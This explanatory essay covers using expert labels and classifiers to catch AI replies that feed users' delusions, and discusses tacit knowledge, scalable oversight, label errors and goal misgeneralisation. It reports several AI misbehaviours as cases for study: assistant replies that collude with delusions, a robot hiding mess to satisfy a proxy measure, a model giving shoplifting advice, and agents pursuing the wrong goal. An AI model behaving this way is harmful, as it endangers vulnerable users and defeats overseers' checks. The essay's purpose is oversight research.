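# Labelling undesirable AI behaviour when experts cannot state the rule

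## Recognising bad behaviour without being able to define it

Labelling is one of the main ways developers teach an AI system what counts as bad behaviour. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, and a second model learns to imitate their verdicts so that it can judge the many examples nobody has time to read. Labelling matters most when experts can recognise bad behaviour but cannot define it well enough to identify new cases. Their labels then have to substitute for a definition, and anyone who runs or assesses such a scheme needs to know when they can do so and how they fail.

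### An assistant for people in distress

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant for people in mental distress. The assistant sends 1,000,000 replies a month, and 1 in 1,000 of them feeds a delusion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) defines a delusion as a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift. If feeding a delusion is the only fault that counts, the assistant sends 1,000 bad replies and 999,000 acceptable ones a month. A real company would not know the true rate, but fixing one here makes the arithmetic possible. The company employs clinicians who can tell from reading a conversation whether the assistant's reply has fed a delusion.

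Although the company is hypothetical, the problem is real. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) describes growing concern about delusions that form or strengthen during long exchanges with chatbots, and notes that some episodes have ended in psychiatric hospitalisation. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures measure signs of illness among the general public, not how often the chatbot replied badly. An assistant built for people in distress would presumably have a far higher share of such users.

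The company would prefer a written rule to relying on clinicians, so it asks them for one. They first suggest "never affirm a belief that has no basis in reality". (OpenAI has similarly told its models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs.) Then a user writes that the neighbours are sending messages through the radiators. The assistant answers that this sounds exhausting, asks what time the messages usually come, and suggests keeping a log of them. Nothing in the reply affirms the belief, but the clinicians still object because it treats the messages as something that can be logged and gives the user a nightly task focused on them.

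So the clinicians add "and always point the user towards outside help" to the rule. The assistant now answers that it cannot tell what is behind the radiators, that nobody should have to face this alone, and that a firm that sweeps homes for listening devices could come and look. This reply follows both parts of the rule and is arguably worse than the previous one. A similar reply has been reported. Futurism's *Hammer of Witches*, a news report on a study of chatbots and simulated delusional users, describes OpenAI's GPT-4o validating a user's strange observation about a mirror and suggesting a call to a paranormal investigator. The clinicians could revise the rule again, but each revision excludes the last bad reply and still allows a new one. If they changed "outside help" to "a mental-health professional", the assistant could advise telling a psychiatrist about the messages so that an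 official record of them exists.

A much stricter rule does not solve the problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises clinical guidance as validating the person's distress without endorsing the delusion, and avoiding both blunt confrontation and collusion. A rule requiring the assistant to contradict the belief would conflict with this guidance. So would a ban on discussing the belief, because the guidance recommends exploring how it affects the person's feelings and behaviour. For example, asking how the messages affect someone's sleep is good practice, but asking what time the messages arrive may well be collusion, though a clinician might have a reason to ask even that. The two questions are worded almost alike, yet the clinicians have little trouble telling them apart in context.

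### The working vocabulary

The clinicians failed to produce a *specification*, an explicit statement of what a system must or must not do, exact enough that someone other than its author can apply it. Developers do publish such statements for their models, sometimes calling them "constitutions". Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, calls publishing them an emerging best practice. It also treats the precise boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour as hard to define, and links failures in specification to incidents involving psychosis and suicide among users.

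The clinicians can produce *labels*. A label is an expert's recorded verdict on one example of behaviour, here "bad" or "acceptable". With enough labelled replies, the company can train a *classifier*, a model that sorts examples into classes. Given a new reply, the classifier predicts which verdict a clinician would give. The company can use it to block any reply it classes as bad before the reply reaches the user.

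The company can also use the labels to change the assistant itself. It trains a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to score each output. The assistant produces replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Researchers call the system in training the *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions or outputs. This is a rule in the mathematical sense, in that it takes in a conversation and gives out a reply, but nobody has written it down. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure as feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. They say it appeals because people find it easier to identify good behaviour than to demonstrate it or write a scoring formula for it.

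A clinician's label or a model's prediction can be wrong in two ways. A *false negative* is bad behaviour marked or predicted as acceptable, as when the reply about the log of messages goes through. A *false positive* is acceptable behaviour marked or predicted as bad. False positives also do harm here, because a frightened person does not get a reply that would have helped.

The *base rate* is the share of all behaviour that is actually bad, 0.1% in the example. A base rate this low makes some familiar measures nearly useless. A classifier that marked every reply as acceptable would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss all 1,000 bad replies each month.

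### Why recognising can be easier than defining

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a face they know among a thousand others but usually cannot say how. He called this *tacit knowledge*, a convenient term for what the clinicians have. A *tacit rule* is a standard that an expert applies with some consistency but cannot fully put into words.

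Experts can recognise bad replies without being able to define them partly because the two tasks are so different. A clinician can recognise a bad reply by judging a single case with the whole conversation on the page. Defining bad replies requires naming in advance the features that separate all bad cases from all acceptable ones, including cases no one has met yet, in words that a stranger would apply the same way. The clinician can rely on combinations of tone, timing and context that have no names when judging a case, but not when writing a definition.

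Builders of *expert systems* ran into this difficulty decades ago. These programs were meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions by applying many if-then rules, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere worked with doctors to write. As the programs moved from demonstrations towards industrial use, getting the rules from the experts proved to be one of the most critical steps, and the difficulty of doing so became known as the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. *Expert Cognition Dashboard* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites Robert Hoffman's 1987 explanation that experts may be unable to put into words the perceptual cues, distinctions and reasoning that guide their decisions.

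Researchers tried structured interviews and had experts think aloud while they worked. They also used card sorting, in which an expert sorts cases into piles and then tries to name what separates the piles. Sorting the cases is labelling. An expert system also needed the naming step, because it could run only on stated rules. A classifier can learn from the piles alone, so a company can train one even when it cannot write the rule. However, the company cannot read the rule the classifier learns, so it can no longer check the standard by looking at it.

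Polanyi's observation shows only that the expert cannot readily state the rule. A rule may still exist, and sometimes an observer can find it. In the 1980s, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were developing a home bread-making machine but could not work out how to mechanise kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker and eventually noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. The engineers then spent about a year building that motion into a prototype. When an expert cannot explain a judgement, there is therefore reason to look harder for the rule before paying for labels, though the search may fail. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's judgement written criteria fail to capture, and found some remainder in every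 field they studied.

### Too little judgement to go round

The clinicians can judge any one reply without being able to state the rule, but there are too many replies for them to read. At two minutes each, a month's output would take them about 33,000 hours, or more than 200 people working full time.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called this kind of shortage *scalable oversight*. The designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking a human about a given situation, but cannot ask often. The system may then extrapolate badly from the few answers it gets. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. It could ask people whether they had lost anything, but only occasionally.

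The true standard for the robot might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. No one can supply that verdict for every training example, so the designer uses something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. But a robot can do well on that measure by hiding the mess, which wouldn't meet the true standard. Amodei and colleagues proposed combining a small number of the time-consuming judgements with frequent use of an imperfect substitute, which the system might itself learn from those judgements. Similarly, in the labelling scheme, the clinicians judge a small fraction of replies, and a classifier trained on their judgements runs on every reply.

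The term has since widened. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two difficulties under it, the cost of frequent human evaluation and behaviour too complex for people to evaluate well. By 2026 Singapore AISI was using it for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. It can be defined broadly enough to cover these uses as ways to supervise AI systems whose outputs are too many or too difficult for people to judge one by one unaided. More labels, or a model that extends them to more outputs, can help when there are too many outputs to judge. They help much less when the outputs are too difficult, because the labels themselves are then in doubt.

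### What the expert can state, recognise, or neither

Whether labels are worth collecting depends on what the expert can do with the behaviour in question.

Sometimes experts can state the rule. Clinicians might agree, for example, that the assistant must never, on its own authority, tell a user to stop taking prescribed medication. The wording will need some tidying, but a stranger could apply the rule, and so could a model given it in its instructions. Collecting thousands of labels to teach a classifier the same rule would be slow, and the classifier would learn any mistakes the labellers made. A modest number of labels is still useful for testing whether the rule produces the verdicts the experts expected.

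Sometimes an expert can recognise a behaviour but not state the rule, as when a clinician can tell that a reply feeds a delusion but cannot define what counts as feeding one. Labels are most useful in these cases because they carry reliable information that the company cannot get in writing. This depends on the expert's verdicts being consistent. If a clinician would call the same reply bad on Monday and acceptable on Thursday, there may be no tacit rule for a model to learn.

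Sometimes the expert can neither define the bad behaviour nor recognise it. Suppose an AI assistant condenses a patient's long medical history into a page for the next doctor. A clinician may find the page clear and sensible without realising that it omits a dangerous drug reaction. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Labels gathered under these conditions record which summaries look right. A model trained on them learns to produce or approve such summaries, and more labels of the same kind make it better at doing so.

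One product can present all of these situations at once, so each behaviour has to be sorted separately. The sorting can also change over time. For example, a clinician who has labelled a few hundred replies may notice a pattern and become able to state part of the rule.

### Cases never judged and cases judged wrongly

Even where labels are strongest, they can fall short in two ways. Labelling is *incomplete* when no expert has judged some of the cases. If the clinicians label 5,000 of a month's million replies, the other 995,000 go unread. This need not do harm, since a classifier is meant to extend verdicts to unread cases. It does harm when there is a *coverage gap*, meaning that a whole kind of bad reply has few or no labelled examples. For example, the labelled replies might all concern users who think someone is persecuting them, and none concern users who believe they have a divine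 mission. The classifier then has to extrapolate from the clinicians' verdicts on the first kind to the second.

Labelling is *inaccurate* when an expert judges a case wrongly. For example, a tired clinician skims the reply about the log of messages, notices its warm tone, and marks it acceptable. Casper and colleagues list limited time, attention and care among the ordinary causes of such mistakes. They also note that evaluators are commonly paid per example, which rewards them for cutting corners.

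Incomplete and inaccurate labelling can look identical from outside, because either can lead the classifier to pass a reply that a careful clinician would have stopped. To tell them apart, the company has to search the training data for similar replies. If it finds none, the labelling was incomplete, and the company needs to find and label cases of that kind. If it finds several, all marked acceptable, the labels were inaccurate, and collecting more from the same clinicians under the same conditions may only repeat the mistake. Both remedies take the same clinicians' time, so a second reading of old cases leaves less time for labelling new ones.

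## Testing whether the rule can be written down

The clinicians' failed drafts are weak evidence that nobody could write the rule, because the company never measured how often any draft led to the right verdict. Before paying for thousands of labels, the company can use a few hundred to test whether a written rule predicts the clinicians' verdicts as well as a model trained on those verdicts does.

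### How to run the test

The clinicians first label a set of replies, say 600. Only 1 in 1,000 replies is bad, so a random 600 would more likely than not contain no bad ones. The company therefore has to choose the replies so that about half are bad. It then sets 200 aside at random, and nobody who writes the rule or trains the model sees those 200.

The clinicians write their rule with the other 400 replies in front of them and revise it until they are satisfied. Someone who took no part in the writing then applies the rule to the 200 unseen replies. This person should not be a clinician, because a clinician could fill gaps in the wording from experience. A language model is faster, but it could also fill some of the gaps because it was trained on a good deal of text about delusions. A sensible control is to have the same model judge the replies without the rule, and to credit the rule only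 with the improvement over that result.

Meanwhile, the company's engineers train a classifier on the 400 labels and run it on the same 200 replies. A few weeks later, the clinicians label the 200 replies again without seeing their first labels. The company then measures how often the rule, the classifier and the clinicians' second labels each match the clinicians' first labels.

Suppose the clinicians repeat their verdict on 92% of the replies, the classifier matches it on 88%, and the rule matches it on 76%. The *articulability gap* is how much better a model trained directly on judgements predicts them than one restricted to criteria stated in words. Here the gap is 12 percentage points, or 24 replies, so the labels contain information that the written rule leaves out. With 200 cases, each of these rates has a standard error of 2 or 3 points, so a 12-point gap is unlikely to be chance,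 but a three-point gap is only six replies and is weak evidence.

Other results call for other responses. If the rule also reached 88%, the company could simply use the rule. If the rule and the classifier both stuck at 76%, the clinicians would have a standard that neither had captured. Perhaps 400 labels were too few, or the classifier was too weak, and the test would not have shown whether words could do the job. If the clinicians repeated their own verdicts only 60% of the time, when coin-flipping would give 50%, there would be hardly any standard to capture. (Clinicians who are each consistent but disagree with one another are a separate problem.)

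The other two scores can be somewhat higher than the clinicians' consistency with themselves without anything having gone wrong. A clinician might have a settled view of every reply but slip at random on 5% of readings. Two readings of the same reply would agree when neither or both were slips, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. A classifier that had learned the settled view perfectly would match the first reading 95% of the time.

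### When experts write the rule themselves

Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, ran an experiment very close to this test. They gave business students four ratings for each of 100 hypothetical lecturers, on things like teaching method and attitude towards students, and asked for an overall grade on a five-point scale. The students then tried to write if-then rules that would reproduce their own grades. Most finished the grading in under twenty minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules. Of the 39 who did the grading, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction.

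For each of those 14, Ben-David and Mandel trained models on 70% of the student's grades and used the other 30% to compare the models with the student's rules. They measured mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual grades, so lower is better. Neural networks averaged 0.319 and the students' rules averaged 1.269. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so predicting the average grade for every lecturer would have produced an error of roughly 1, slightly better than the students' rules did on average.

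The students' standard could still be written down. A regression, here just a weighted sum of the four ratings, averaged 0.533 and beat the written rules for 13 of the 14 students. The students seem to have followed something fairly simple that they could not report. But they were not experienced decision-makers, and they did not revise their first draft of the rules, so the experiment probably understates what an expert with time for revision could do.

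Michalski and Chilausky (1980) found a similar pattern in the diagnosis of soybean diseases. They obtained one set of rules directly from experts and had a program derive another from diagnosed examples. The program's rules did better on a few hundred test cases. Both sets consisted of readable if-then rules, so again it was possible to write the standard down, but the experts were not the best people to write it. The comparison did not fully separate the two methods because, as Ben-David and Mandel point out, the learning program, AQ11, also used prior knowledge from experts.

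People may misreport their own standard because they don't know how they made their judgements. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed that people often lack this knowledge, and instead offer a plausible theory of what would cause such a judgement. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 86% of readers thought that a description of a baby's messy crib had made an extract from a novel more moving, but readers whose copy lacked the description found the extract just as moving.

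*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises these findings, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants' answers could reflect what the experimental situation seemed to demand. Clinical judgement also differs from choosing between identical stockings, because there are real differences between cases and the expert has spent years discussing them. Still, the clinicians could easily write down what their training says should matter, which may not be what influences their judgements. Colleagues with the same training would find the rule convincing. The company should therefore give little weight to whether a rule sounds right to the people who wrote it, and look at how well it performs on unseen cases.

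Experts can also know exactly what they want and still write it down wrongly. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a *reward function* is the formula that assigns the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with a background in the field, most of them graduate students, to write a reward function for a small game. A simulated creature on a grid must spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, but 53% of the participants chose numbers that failed to encode the task. In at least some layouts of the grid, the best strategy for collecting reward under their function was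 not the one they intended.

One participant set the reward at -1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, -0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither, reasoning that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. The creature therefore earns 0.3 for every step it spends hungry beside the water, so its best strategy is to stay there drinking forever. Most participants (83%) rated the situations one at a time in this way, although the system adds up reward over the whole game. A simpler reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available learning algorithms.

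In a 2025 talk, *On Specification Data*, Booth concluded from the evidence that experts are bad at writing reward functions even in a trivial setting. The participants understood the goal but did not foresee what a system would do with their wording. The clinicians made the same kind of mistake with "always point the user towards outside help". This is a different failure from the students' inability to report how they graded.

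### When someone else finds the rule

Chick sexing is a favourite example of a skill that experts cannot put into words. Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females within a day of hatching, and professionals can sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that these professionals say they have no idea how they decide in many cases.

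Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of a set of pictures, then worked out the rule themselves by comparing the circled areas. A bump the size of a pinhead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They put the distinction on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read.

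People with no experience of the task then judged 18 pictures twice. Those who read the sheet in between improved from 60.5% correct to 84%, while a comparison group that did not see it fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same pictures. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to find the same pictures hard as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The sheet therefore seems to have taught the novices much of the professionals' standard, rather than a different method that also worked.

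One minute had not made them professionals. The pictures came from a collection chosen to show rare and difficult types, whereas a professional with a live bird can press on the bump and watch it change. Handling the chick is also a skill. The professionals estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, then a few years to master all the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that where the shape of the bump is unclear, a sexer has to match the chick against remembered examples. If so, a short rule is enough for most chicks, but sexers need remembered examples for the rest. None of the professionals recalled being shown a simple diagram like the one on the sheet.

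The same approach might work with the clinicians. An interviewer could ask them to underline the words that decided each verdict. In the replies about the radiators, they might underline the advice to keep a log, the firm that could come and look, and the official record that a psychiatrist could make. Someone comparing these passages could notice that each one helps the user gather evidence for the belief. A rule against such help would have excluded all three replies. It wouldn't exclude every reply that reinforces a delusion, but it is a better draft than anything the clinicians produced by reacting to one reply at a time.

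Sometimes an observer can recover a usable formula from experts' verdicts alone. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and the task was commonly thought to require spotting complex patterns among those scores. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

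In 86% of cases the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the others, they were still more accurate 72% of the time. The margin was small, with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Goldberg's explanation, which uses the same reasoning as the calculation about slips, is that the formula keeps the psychologist's general strategy but leaves out the errors due to boredom or fatigue. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings cancels much of the same error, and the average had a higher correlation with the diagnosis, 0.35. A formula fitted to that average was no more accurate than the average itself.

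Goldberg's results don't establish that he had found the psychologists' rule. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear formulas with random weights outperform real judges, so a formula can beat an expert without resembling the expert's reasoning. A better guide is how well the formula predicts the expert's own verdicts. Goldberg's formulas had an average correlation of 0.77 with the psychologists' ratings, which is close but leaves a good deal unexplained. Some of what the formulas missed may not be worth capturing, because that part of the ratings had almost no relation to the part of the diagnoses that a formula could not predict (a correlation of 0.08).

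A bigger obstacle to applying this result to the assistant is that the clinicians start from a conversation. Goldberg's psychologists and Ben-David and Mandel's students started from a handful of numbers, so somebody had already decided what to notice about each case. Much of the clinicians' skill may lie in noticing features of the conversation, and a weighted sum can't include features that nobody has named.

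### How much stated criteria leave out

Spangher and colleagues ran the comparison on whole texts and on a much larger scale. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They built 42 prediction tasks from it, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many upvotes readers gave a story. People had already made all these judgements as part of their ordinary activities, rather than for the researchers.

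For each task they compared three nested models, each of which could use everything available to the one before. The first used only the output of computer programs, which can check, for example, whether a change to some code passes its tests. The second added criteria stated in words, such as whether a story can be read aloud without stumbling. A language model, called the judge, scored every text on each criterion. The third, called the full model, added the text itself. It was a language model trained on the texts, the criterion scores and the human judgements. The second model's lead over the first is the *verifiability gap*, which measures what people can state but a program cannot check. The third model's lead over the second is the *articulability gap*.

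The comparison would be unfair if the stated criteria were poor, so Spangher and colleagues used four automated methods that propose criteria from labelled examples. They also drew on a bank of 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that was not preferred. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For upvotes on short stories, the model with stated criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. To find the share of the predictable preference that stated criteria capture, subtract the 0.5 that guessing would earn from both scores and divide:

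(0.665 - 0.5) / (0.792 - 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The other 43% is the articulability gap, measured as a share of what the full model could predict. The full model is far from perfect, so this is not 43% of everything that makes readers upvote a story.

This share varied widely from task to task:

| What the models predicted | Share captured by stated criteria |
|---|---|
| Stories on editors' and judges' best-of lists | 100% (no gap) |
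| Joke upvotes | about 85% |
| Coding tasks | 72–92% |
| Mathematics tasks | 74–92% |
| Academic paper prizes | 64% |
| Paper acceptance | 61% |
| Paper citations | 58% |
| Story upvotes | 57% |

Stated criteria did best where experts had picked a few winners from a pool, and worst where a crowd had voted. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people made each decision (a correlation of 0.46). This is mildly encouraging for the company, because its labels come from a few clinicians applying a professional standard. But a few experts also decide whether a paper is accepted, and stated criteria missed 39% there.

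### Whether the gap is real

The obvious objection is that a longer search would have turned up better criteria. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimated that it would level off at 0.668. For this they used *capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch an animal they have caught before. If a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria that earlier rounds had found, few can be left. Where G is the improvement from the latest round and μ is the share of its proposals that were new, they estimate that all further rounds could add at most about

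G × μ / (1 - μ)

If the latest round had added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals had been new, for instance, further searching could add at most 0.004 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.001. This estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so one rare but very informative criterion could make it too low. Biederman and Shiffrar found such a criterion for sexing chicks, though they found it by interviewing an expert and looking where he pointed.

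Spangher and colleagues tested whether the criteria were good but the judge applied them badly. They optimised the wording of the criteria and tried judges of different sizes and families. They estimated that an ideal judge would change the stated-criteria model's score by at most 0.031, compared with a gap of 0.127 on the story task. Several other ways of combining the criteria made no difference. They could only partly reconstruct the full model's scores from the criterion scores, and the part they could not reconstruct accounted for 85% of the gap on the story task.

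A more serious worry is that the full model had learned something irrelevant. A story's upvotes depend partly on when its author posted it, and a model that picks up traces of this in the text will predict upvotes better without having learned anything more about stories. Spangher and colleagues searched for such clues and corrected for them. On the story task, the correction lowered the full model's score by about 0.05, and they estimated that the score would eventually settle at 0.73. They estimated that 34–43% of the preference was unstated. A more conservative calculation, using the highest estimate for stated criteria (0.668) and the lowest for the full model (0.73), still leaves about 27% unstated. I am much more confident that a gap exists on this task than I am about its exact size.

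### What choosing by stated criteria loses

When several texts competed, such as answers to the same question, the two models sometimes picked different winners. In those cases, people had more often chosen the full model's pick, by a ratio of 1.5 to 1 for story upvotes and 4.4 to 1 for paper citations.

Spangher and colleagues then asked what would happen if developers selected a model's output by stated criteria. For each of many prompts, they gathered 18 machine-written responses along with human ones, and had the full model and the stated-criteria model rank them all. The full model's top-ranked response averaged about the 70th percentile in the stated-criteria ranking, while the top-ranked response by stated criteria averaged only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. Selecting by the full model therefore sacrificed less on the stated criteria than selecting by the criteria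 sacrificed on the full model's broader measure. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

For one prompt, about a necromancer, the stated-criteria model's top choice was a scene between master and apprentice. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it had top marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue, which had top marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. Each model ranked the other's top choice around tenth out of 22.

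This is weaker evidence than the comparison with real choices. No person judged the machine-written texts, so the full model might be wrong about them. Spangher and colleagues also did not train a model on either ranking. Some of the asymmetry comes from the design of the comparison, because the full model receives the criterion scores but the stated-criteria model does not receive the text.

### How far the result carries over to safety

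The 42 tasks measure what people prefer, not safety violations, and a gap averaged over thousands of ordinary texts reveals little about rare and dangerous ones. Stated criteria might capture 90% of the clinicians' judgement overall, but what they miss might be mostly replies that feed delusions, or only matters of tone. To find out, the company has to measure the gap on its own labels and then read the cases where the rule failed.

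The gap also depends on the judge. Stated criteria did surprisingly well on jokes, and one of the strongest was how shareable a joke is. Scoring that requires a fair idea of what people like to share, much of which must come from the judge because the criterion doesn't spell it out. A better judge could therefore shrink the gap even if the rule stayed the same. The gap depends just as much on the full model. Spangher and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model might have learned more from the same texts.

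Finally, no expert wrote criteria for the study. Spangher and colleagues concede that a rubric written by someone who knows the field might capture what theirs missed. The older experiments make it hard to predict whether it would, because the experts' own rules did poorly on soybeans, while an interviewer working with an expert did very well on chicks. Spangher and colleagues also don't claim that what remains is tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, and a comparison of this kind can't do more than that.

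### Writing what can be written and labelling the remainder

People can often state only part of the skill, so the company can use a rule for some cases and labels for the rest. It can test the rule clause by clause and keep each clause that reliably gives the clinicians' verdict on the cases it covers. Where a clause and a classifier do about equally well, the company should prefer the clause, because people can read and correct it.

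A clause can be worth keeping even if it misses most of the bad replies. Suppose the ban on helping the user gather evidence catches 40 of the 100 bad replies in the unseen set and wrongly flags one of the 100 acceptable ones. The company can add the ban to the assistant's instructions straight away, but it should not yet use it to block replies automatically, because wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable replies would withhold almost 10,000 of them a month.

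The 60 bad replies that the clause missed show where labels are needed. If the clinicians give the same verdicts on them a few weeks later, the company should collect more labels on replies of that kind. If their verdicts change, more labels will not help until someone finds out why. If the verdicts are steady but a trained classifier cannot predict them either, those replies should go to a clinician, at least until there are enough labels to try again. After each new batch of labels, an interviewer can reread the underlined passages for another clause.

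## Choosing the form of label and training on it

The model has to learn from examples the part of the clinicians' judgement that nobody could write down. Labels alone can't replace a rule, because they settle only the cases they cover. Many rules fit every labelled case but disagree on other cases, and the model learns one of them.

### Many rules fit the same labels

Suppose the clinicians have labelled four replies to the user who believes the neighbours are sending messages through the radiators:

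| Reply | Seeks or supplies evidence for the belief | Tells the user to do something | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests keeping a log of the messages | yes | yes | bad |
| Suggests hiring a firm to look for listening devices | yes | yes | bad |
| Says that the nights sound exhausting | no | no | acceptable |
| Asks how the user has been sleeping | no | no | acceptable |

Under the evidence rule, a reply is bad if it seeks or supplies evidence for the belief. Under the instruction rule, a reply is bad if it tells the user to do something. Both rules classify all four replies correctly, but they give different results for other replies. A suggestion to ring a crisis line if the fear gets worse is bad only under the instruction rule, while a remark that the messages do seem to match the neighbours' working hours is bad only under the evidence rule. A classifier that had learned the instruction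 rule would block the helpful suggestion and let the harmful remark through, even though every label it was trained on was correct.

Two yes-or-no features allow four combinations, and the labels cover only two of them, so four rules fit. (The other two call a reply bad if it has either feature, or only if it has both.) In general, if n such features describe a reply and the labels cover k of the 2ⁿ combinations, the number of rules that fit is

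2^(2ⁿ - k)

With ten binary features and yes-or-no labels on 200 of the 1,024 possible combinations, 2⁸²⁴ different rules fit the labels. Labelling one new combination would halve that number, but a thousand more labels on the same 200 would not change it.

A learner tends to settle on some kinds of rule rather than others that fit the data equally well. This tendency is called its *inductive bias*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a model's parameters that both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Training may reach either one, depending on the inductive bias and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

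Examples work well when the learner's bias happens to match the expert's standard. A large language model has been trained on a good deal of text about delusions, so it might learn something close to the evidence rule from a few dozen labels. A small classifier might well learn the instruction rule instead, because detecting an instruction is easier than working out what would count as evidence for someone's belief.

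### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers have produced the same problem, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*, in agents trained by trial and error. A system with this problem stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe the system's behaviour and do not require it to represent a goal internally.

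*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent generally went past it and continued competently to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

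It is hard to predict which rule a learner will favour. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects and found roughly the opposite, with shape tending to matter more than colour. When agents were trained on two goals in turn, preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal. An assistant has been through several stages of training before the clinicians see it, so the same labels could affect two models differently.

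Language models can misgeneralise in this way from a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's large model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" Every example was consistent with the rule of asking at least one question before answering.

They also discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. The labelling may have been incomplete, because if the labellers saw few harmful questions, the rule "be informative" would have fitted nearly all their verdicts. Or it may have been inaccurate, because their instructions put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, which could have led them to prefer such answers.

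Training a model on some kinds of case can make it worse on others. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a small language model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions tagged A and refuses those tagged B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. This made the model answer as Alice every time, so accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63 while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the tag.

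The researchers designed the model to fail, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. Shah and colleagues also constructed many of their examples deliberately. Still, the company should not assume that training on replies about persecution will leave replies about divine missions unchanged.

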